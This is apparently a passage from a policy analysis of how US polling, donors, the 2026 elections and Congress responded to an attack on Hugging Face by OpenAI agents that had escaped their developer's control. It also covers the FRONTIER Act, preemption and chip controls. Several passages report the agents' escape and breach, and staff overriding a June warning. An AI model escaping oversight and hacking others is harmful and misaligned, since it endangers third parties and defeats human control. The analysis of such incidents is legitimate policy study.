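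Navigator Research has better evidence on salience. It asks people to choose the five issues they think matter most for the president and Congress, and each national wave covers about 1,000 registered voters (*Navigator Update*, 2025). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports the results up to October. The table shows them alongside responses to other questions that pollsters asked both before and after July, including some from Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

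| View | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among the five top priorities | 7% (December) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) | Navigator Research |
| AI needs more regulation | 60% (December) | 66% (October) | Navigator Research |
| Favourable and unfavourable views of AI | 49% and 41% (December) | 42% and 51% (September), 46% and 45% (October) | Boudreau; Navigator Research |
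| Opposed to a data centre nearby | 32% (December) | 58% (September) | Boudreau |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | About the same as in October (August 2025) | 62% (October) | Reuters |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October) | Reuters |

The share of respondents who named AI as a priority rose four points in the eight months to August and ten points in the next two. With samples of this size, chance would seldom produce a five-point change from one month to the next, so the increase is probably real. Its timing fits the August reports on the attack better than the first announcement in July.

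Also in September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and leading AI companies called for slower development. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. The attention may therefore be due as much to warnings from AI companies and their employees as to the breaches. If so, a change within the coalition helped to increase public attention, which can in turn change a coalition.

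Although the attack involved agents that had escaped their developer's control, the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind was about the same in October 2026 as 14 months earlier. People can change their minds about AI in that time, since opposition to using it to choose military targets rose by eight points. The incidents most likely reminded people of a fear they already had and moved it up their list of concerns.

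Views of AI recovered while voters were still giving the issue higher priority. Between September and October, Republicans went from almost evenly divided on AI to 54% favourable and 39% unfavourable. Navigator Research notes that President Trump had recently met AI executives and argued that their companies should regulate themselves. Republican voters may have followed his lead, but two polls are weak evidence for that.

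Even in October, AI's 21% put it level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). Most people were also unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI (65%) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (83%).

#### Neither party owned the issue

Culpepper argued that politicians should be more tempted to defy business when the public pays more attention to an issue, but in autumn 2026 voters did not agree on which party to reward on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a September *New York Times*/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI. Navigator's October poll gave Democrats a lead of 32% to 23%, but 44% of respondents trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

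Voters had clearer views on policy. An Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar preference for slowing development without stopping it. A politician from either party could therefore have gained by taking up the issue, though Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think development was too fast (about three quarters compared with about half).

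### The exit polls

In NBC's exit poll on 3 November, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

The 56% is not directly comparable with the 21% who had made AI a top priority a month earlier, because the two questions measure different things. Navigator limits people to five issues, so choosing AI means leaving out another, whereas voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres. Someone who voted against a candidate over a noisy data centre and a higher electricity bill would have answered yes, even if they had never heard of Hugging Face.

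Voters are less likely to choose AI when they have to name an issue without prompting. From 6 to 12 July, just before the first disclosure, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name the one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss. Economic issues led by a wide margin, and many voters mentioned prices. Asking the same open question in late October would have been a better test of salience than the exit poll.

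### Data centres, jobs and the swing to the Democrats

Data centres are a serious rival explanation for the change in opinion. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 26 points between December and September, while support for more AI regulation rose by six points over nearly the same period. People's main worries about data centres were high energy use and utility bills (44%) and scarce water (38%), neither of which depends on an AI incident. Boudreau also found that AI itself was less popular in rural areas, where companies are building many data centres, than in cities.

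The AI super PACs' retreat from contested races may have had the same cause. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". His list of grievances also included a safety concern, that AI systems would "maybe kill us all".

Some evidence does suggest that the incidents played a role. When Navigator asked people in October to pick their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and the effects on society, at 35% each. In its July poll of contested districts, the messages that worried people most were about children and rising prices. The difference would fit a summer of news about hacking, but the two polls used different lists and samples, and the October category covered scams and weapons as well as cyberattacks.

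Fear for jobs also came before the incidents. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In early June 2026, after a wave of AI-related job cuts, 53% feared that AI could put them or somebody in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than the 60% who said the same of illegal immigration. This fear helps to explain why people distrust AI, but because it was already so common, it explains less well why AI became a priority so quickly after August, unless the election campaign drew voters' attention to it.

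The national swing toward Democrats makes it hard to tell how much AI affected the election results. In the Pew Research Center survey of early July, Democrats already led by 43% to 37% in voting for Congress, and 42% of voters thought of their vote as one against President Trump, compared with 22% who thought of it as one for him. Dozens of Democrats who campaigned against technology companies won in November, but many would have won on that swing alone. To estimate the effect of AI, researchers could compare these candidates with other Democrats in similar districts. For example, if the candidates who campaigned against technology companies beat forecasts by four points and the others by three, campaigning on AI would have added about one point.

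Ballot measures are less affected by the swing, because voters can support a measure and either party's candidates. Voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. These results show that the backlash was not only a product of the swing, although it was again directed at data centres.

A survey experiment could separate these causes. A pollster would divide a random sample into three groups, with one reading about the Hugging Face attack, another reading about electricity bills near a data centre, and the third reading nothing. Everyone would then choose their top five priorities. Suppose 15% of those who read nothing chose AI, compared with 17% of those who read about the attack and 24% of those who read about bills. The attack would look like a minor cause, at least among people who learned of it from the survey. The experiment would not show how long the effect lasted, or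 whether it persisted after people heard the other side's reply.

### Who changed position

Starting in the summer of 2026, a few donors and developers changed position, but the reasons they gave often had little to do with the breaches.

| Who | What changed | Reason given | Likely role of the July incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future | Employees' anger over the campaign against Alex Bores | Small; the race was in June |
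| OpenAI | Called for mandatory national rules on 9 September | In August it had called the attack a "warning shot" | Plausible |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Called for a slower pace of development on 12 September | AI was starting to speed up its own development | Partial at most; he wanted binding rules in June |
| A researcher at Anthropic | Resigned in early September | Fear that AI could wipe out humanity | Unclear |
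| Ron Conway, investor | Left Leading the Future in mid-October | None reported; he began an effort to improve relations with Democrats | Probably small |

#### Brockman and OpenAI's employees

Bloomberg's account of the employees' "massive pushback", which NDTV Profit carried, does not quote Brockman. If he made his decision after the attack on Hugging Face became public, the attack may have strengthened the employees' case. But their complaint was about political spending, and the primary had taken place several weeks earlier.

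The episode shows employees putting pressure on their own company, which Olson and Stigler did not discuss. A developer's employees can organise far more easily than voters because they are a small group, already know one another and can quit for a competitor. Their influence is limited to what their employer needs from them, so OpenAI's employees could embarrass Brockman but could not stop investors outside the company from donating.

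The lost $25 million was about 18% of the sum Leading the Future had announced. The group did not run out of money, so the loss probably did not force it to abandon any race in 2026. The loss may matter more in the next election, especially if other executives expect the same reaction from their own staff.

#### Conway

Conway was Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder. In mid-October, he said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. By then, the group had become a liability among Democrats, who were three weeks from an election that favoured them. An investor who wanted access to the next Congress had good reason to stop donating, whatever he thought about AI agents.

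His departure also does not mean that he now wants strict rules. Conway had opposed New York's RAISE Act, and his new project concerns relations between Silicon Valley and the Democratic Party, which was about to control Congress. If the project succeeds, the industry could regain influence with that party. Conway left one group to approach legislators by another route, which changed the coalition's organisation more than its aims.

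#### The developers

OpenAI has the clearest connection to the incidents, since its agents carried out the attack and it described the result as a warning to the world. Two weeks after the technical report, Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. But OpenAI had supported Illinois's audit law before July, so the incident may have led it to ask for a stronger or faster version of something it already wanted. The call also does not show which side of the preemption dispute OpenAI is on.

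Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. This brought the two competitors' public positions closer together. Amodei had already asked for strict regulation in June, so the essay did not reverse Anthropic's position.

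The Anthropic researcher who resigned and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, warned of a larger danger than hacking. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reports. Such warnings may influence the public because they come from insiders. But these insiders, like many safety researchers, were already worried about AI before July, so their warnings are weak evidence that the incidents changed minds inside the companies.

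#### Republicans

Republicans faced some pressure to change their line. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, called for federal action on AI, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Reuters found that in October, 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, and a third thought the administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough or at all. Byron Donalds's support for state regulation in Florida was another sign that Republican positions were shifting.

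None of this changed the president's position, and he kept arguing that restrictions would help China. His position matters more than Bannon's because he can veto a bill. Republican voters showed little sign of punishing him over AI, and their view of AI improved between September and October.

#### Those who stayed

Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted after the election that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money. He wants stricter rules, so he has an interest in persuading them of this. The first evidence on legislators is mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat for whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000, acknowledged concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal law. That is close to the position of Leading the Future, which Marc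 Andreessen was still backing.

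## What governments did after the 2026 incidents

By early December 2026, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers. Officials had opened investigations and companies had made promises. The main House bill predated the attack, and one of its sponsors was rewriting it.

The table sorts the main American responses by what they oblige a company to do. Talk and voluntary promises oblige it to do nothing. An investigation can make it hand over information, and a binding rule can make it change its conduct if someone enforces the rule. The last column shows which responses were already under way before the incidents, which therefore cannot have caused them.

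| Response | Date in 2026 | Kind | Under way before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House caucus on AI safety | November | Talk | No |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary promise | Apparently not |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Investigation | It began before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | September | Investigation | No |
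| California's two laws on AI auditors | 9 September | Binding on auditors, voluntary for developers | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July, new outline 19 November | Proposed binding rule | Yes, as a draft in June |

Both entries that involve binding rules began before the attack, while the responses that were clearly new imposed no duties on developers.

### Promises and investigations

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

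Self-policing worked in the nuclear industry partly because a regulator could close plants, but no federal agency had clear authority to halt an AI model on safety grounds. The accord promises an outside auditor, which overlaps with the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If the companies keep their word, the accord may make those audits happen sooner. It also helps opponents of legislation argue that a law is unnecessary.

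The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters. Axios reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure did not start it but may have widened it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, responded more directly by opening his own inquiry over the breach. He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have also proposed a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

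Laffont and Tirole's reasoning implies that an investigation can weaken an industry without any new law. Investigations are also practical under divided government. Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers from January 2027, and a committee can issue a subpoena without 60 senators or the president's signature. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If legislators obtained OpenAI's records of the June warning that its staff overrode, they would no longer have to rely on the company's own account.

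The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is weaker because it is an informal group without subpoena power, so a developer can decline to answer its questions. Two Democrats and a Republican chair it, and more than two dozen House members have joined. They plan to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress, drawing on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus could still be useful if it shortens the time between an incident and a credible explanation.

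Stronger committees face resistance inside Congress. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. These legislators may not oppose AI regulation, but their rivalry helps anyone who wants to delay it.

### The draft that was ready in June

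The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Under the draft, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The limit on states and the transparency and audit duties would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

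Two technology trade groups supported the draft, Hendrix reports, while the AFL-CIO trade union federation and two consumer groups objected to the preemption clause. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote on 16 June to oppose the three-year preemption. They warned that technology companies would use such a clause to get state laws struck down in court.

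The draft was also too broad to move quickly. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided most of it into 11 smaller bills, Saxena reports. The safety rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) confirms that the act grew out of the June framework.

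The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the printed text runs to 74 pages and is dated 22 July, so they must have written nearly all of it before they knew what OpenAI's agents had done. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republican sponsors, nevertheless presented the breach as a reason for the bill. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which advocates attach proposals they have already prepared to new problems.

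### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
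| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an outside auditor check compliance each year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed organisation assess continuously whether the safety measures are adequate |

Unlike Illinois's auditors, the licensed assessors in the top tier would judge whether a company's safety plan was good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's SB 53. Under that test, a developer could justify a larger risk by promising a larger benefit. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about the size of both the benefits and the risk.

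The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no minimum amount of harm. Unlike New York's final law, the bill also counts the theft of a model's weights even if no one has been hurt. However, it does not define loss of control, so OpenAI's staff could have argued that they were still in control when they let the evaluation continue despite the June alert.

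The bill's most unusual power is the emergency order. The secretary of commerce could halt or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, in the following steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close.
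2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. While it is still in force, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

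Without a renewal, the secretary could stop a model for at most 135 days. A company that ignored an order would risk fines of $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The same section of the bill also protects developers by making emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary refused to issue an order, no other agency could restrict the model for that reason. The president can fire the secretary, so an administration that dislikes restrictions could leave the power unused without repealing anything.

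Another clause lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Officials would have to aim for a level that still covers the developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk. This limits them, but only loosely, and the banking rollback of 2018 shows how much regulation a higher threshold can undo. Falling computing costs are a good reason to allow increases, but not to bar the department from lowering a threshold if a smaller model proved dangerous.

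The bill also protects the licensed assessors. Nobody could sue them over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few organisations might take on the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. The threat of losing their licence, rather than of being sued, would have to keep them honest. The department would have to revoke the licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

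In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations, although the June draft had included protection for AI employees. Such protection matters most for breaches that stay inside a developer's network, where no outside company like Hugging Face would notice them.

### How the preemption clause changed

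| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules that would give way | Rules on how companies build AI models | New duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk | Only rules less protective than the federal ones |
| Time limit | Three years, unless renewed | None | Not known; Trahan had not released the full text by late November |

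The July version was narrower than the June draft, but it would have lasted longer. It left state laws on children's safety, privacy and consumer protection alone, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected in June, then backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But states would have permanently lost their power over frontier safety unless Congress restored it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause. Because the clause refers to "new substantive obligations", a state might argue that a law it passed in 2025 was not new, and a court would have to decide.

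The time limit on preemption still causes confusion in the debate. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised the bill's three-year preemption at an event on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That limit was in the June draft. The July text has no time limit, which would worry him more.

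On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaces the clause with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

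The timing suggests that the election did more than the attack to change the clause. The first revision was published within a day of OpenAI's announcement, after weeks of objections from consumer groups and state legislators. The second came 16 days after Democrats won the House. The published clause did not change in the four months between, when news coverage of the breaches was at its height. The attack may have helped indirectly by making voters care more about AI, and the summer's events explain the expanded incident reporting better than the election does. But Democrats, having just won a majority, would have had reason to rewrite a compromise with their opponents even without the attack.

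#### Who decides which law is stricter

Floor preemption is hard to apply. A federal law might require incident reports within 72 hours and an audit every year, while a state law requires reports within 24 hours but an audit only every two years. If a court compares the laws clause by clause, the state keeps its reporting deadline but loses its audit rule. If it compares them as a whole, either could count as stricter. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would make this judgement, which may matter as much as the use of the word "floor" in the law.

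At the 1 December event, Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and that courts settle direct conflicts between state and federal duties under ordinary legal principles. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, replied that preemption is not a goal in itself and that companies want a harmonised national approach. Congress could satisfy both men by adopting the strictest state standards as the national rule, but CCIA would then have to decide whether it valued uniformity more than light regulation.

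The *Exxon Valdez* spill settled a similar dispute over oil liability in the states' favour. The AI breaches had not settled this dispute by December, as CCIA was still arguing for a single standard.

#### Where the bill stood in December

The FRONTIER Act had made little formal progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September with five co-sponsors. By mid-November it had 11, from both parties. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan was still reworking the bill. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

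It will also compete with other proposals. Crowell & Moring list an AI "kill switch", federal testing of models and standards on the secure use of AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists. The many bills show interest, but they may also divide reformers who need to agree on one text before attention fades.

### The vote count for 2027

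Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The table assumes that every Democrat supports a safety bill and every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

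Opponents of the bill need 41 senators to block it, and Republicans have 44. If the president vetoes it, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto, so the bill would fail even if ten Republican senators voted to override. An election can therefore change the majority in both chambers and still leave opponents with more votes than they need to block the bill.

Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill. Some Democrats could also oppose it, since Leading the Future has allies in both parties. If five did, supporters would need nine Republican votes to end debate instead of four.

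Trahan's rewrite may make it harder for the bill to get enough votes. Preemption of stricter state laws is the part of the bill that most attracts the industry and many Republicans, so removing it could lose Republican votes even as it gains Democratic ones. Suppose 50 Democratic senators and 15 Republicans would support the July version, for a total of 65. If Trahan's version had the support of all 56 Democrats but only three Republicans, it would get 59 votes and fail. The real numbers are unknown. At least one Republican, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, argued in December 2025 that a national standard should be a floor that lets states go further, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

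Some Republicans will vote for some AI measures. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres and change how the federal government issues permits. The bill addresses voters' fears of higher electricity prices, and its permit changes may help companies that want to build. Companies would gain less from a safety bill without preemption.

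The president has not said whether he would sign the FRONTIER Act, but his administration's opposition to a Utah bill suggests he might not. Fiefia's state bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. The administration might judge a national law differently, since it called for one in its own framework, but it would have less reason to accept a law that leaves the strictest state rules in place.

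### Why chip controls moved faster

Congress acted much faster on a related subject in the same weeks. In late October, a national-security scandal at Nvidia drew attention to how advanced AI chips reach China. By 3 December, five weeks later, House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to add three bills on the subject to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

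The bills cover different routes to the same technology:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling their most advanced chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or checking inventory.
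- The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

None of them was law by 4 December, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill. But Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, and a president who wants to stop one clause has to veto the whole bill. A committee chair who opposes a clause has to keep it out during negotiations, because it is very hard to remove later.

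In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. The 2026 measures also involved Nvidia and the defence bill, but they survived the negotiations. The scandal is the obvious explanation, but Nvidia also had less to lose. It had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not have the chips that the new ban covers, so the White House would have lost little by accepting the ban.

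The chip bills differed from the FRONTIER Act in several other ways. They had been in preparation for months and changed little at the end, whereas Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act's central clause. The leaders of both House parties supported chip restrictions. The industry uses the argument about China against AI regulation, but the same argument favours export restrictions. A legislator can vote to keep chips from China without seeming to slow American developers.

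Lobbying still softened the Match Act. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, from servicing some machines they had already sold to Chinese customers. The revised version allows this with American permission, which fits Peltzman's model of compromise.

The executive branch acted even faster. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it took enforcement action by putting seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Both steps came within a month of the first reports. The department could act because export law already gave it the authority, whereas officials had no equivalent frontier safety law to apply after the AI breaches.

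Congress could also pass a frontier safety law as part of a defence bill, and from 2027 Democrats will have more say over what goes into one. But both sides can use defence bills this way, as the failed attempt to add a ban on state AI rules in 2025 showed.

### The same incidents under other governments

Because the breaches were reported worldwide, comparing jurisdictions helps to show what difference existing law makes. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a few weeks after the attack. It has since used its powers to request information. This is an early step in enforcement and may lead to nothing. But a developer that breaches its duties under the AI Act can be penalised, unlike a company that breaches the White House Accord. The Act predates the incidents, so they could have affected only how it is used.

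Australia responded with an inquiry, which can recommend rules but cannot impose them. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A British government with a majority faces no filibuster or presidential veto, so veto points cannot explain why there is no bill. The government may have other priorities, or it may want to attract AI companies.

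American states can also act without Congress. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, which in most states lets a party pass an ordinary bill without the other party's votes. Fiefia will try again in Utah. Four months after the White House opposed his bill, he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. State legislatures can adopt the texts that California, New York and Illinois have already tested, but under the July version of the FRONTIER Act their new laws on frontier safety would have no force.
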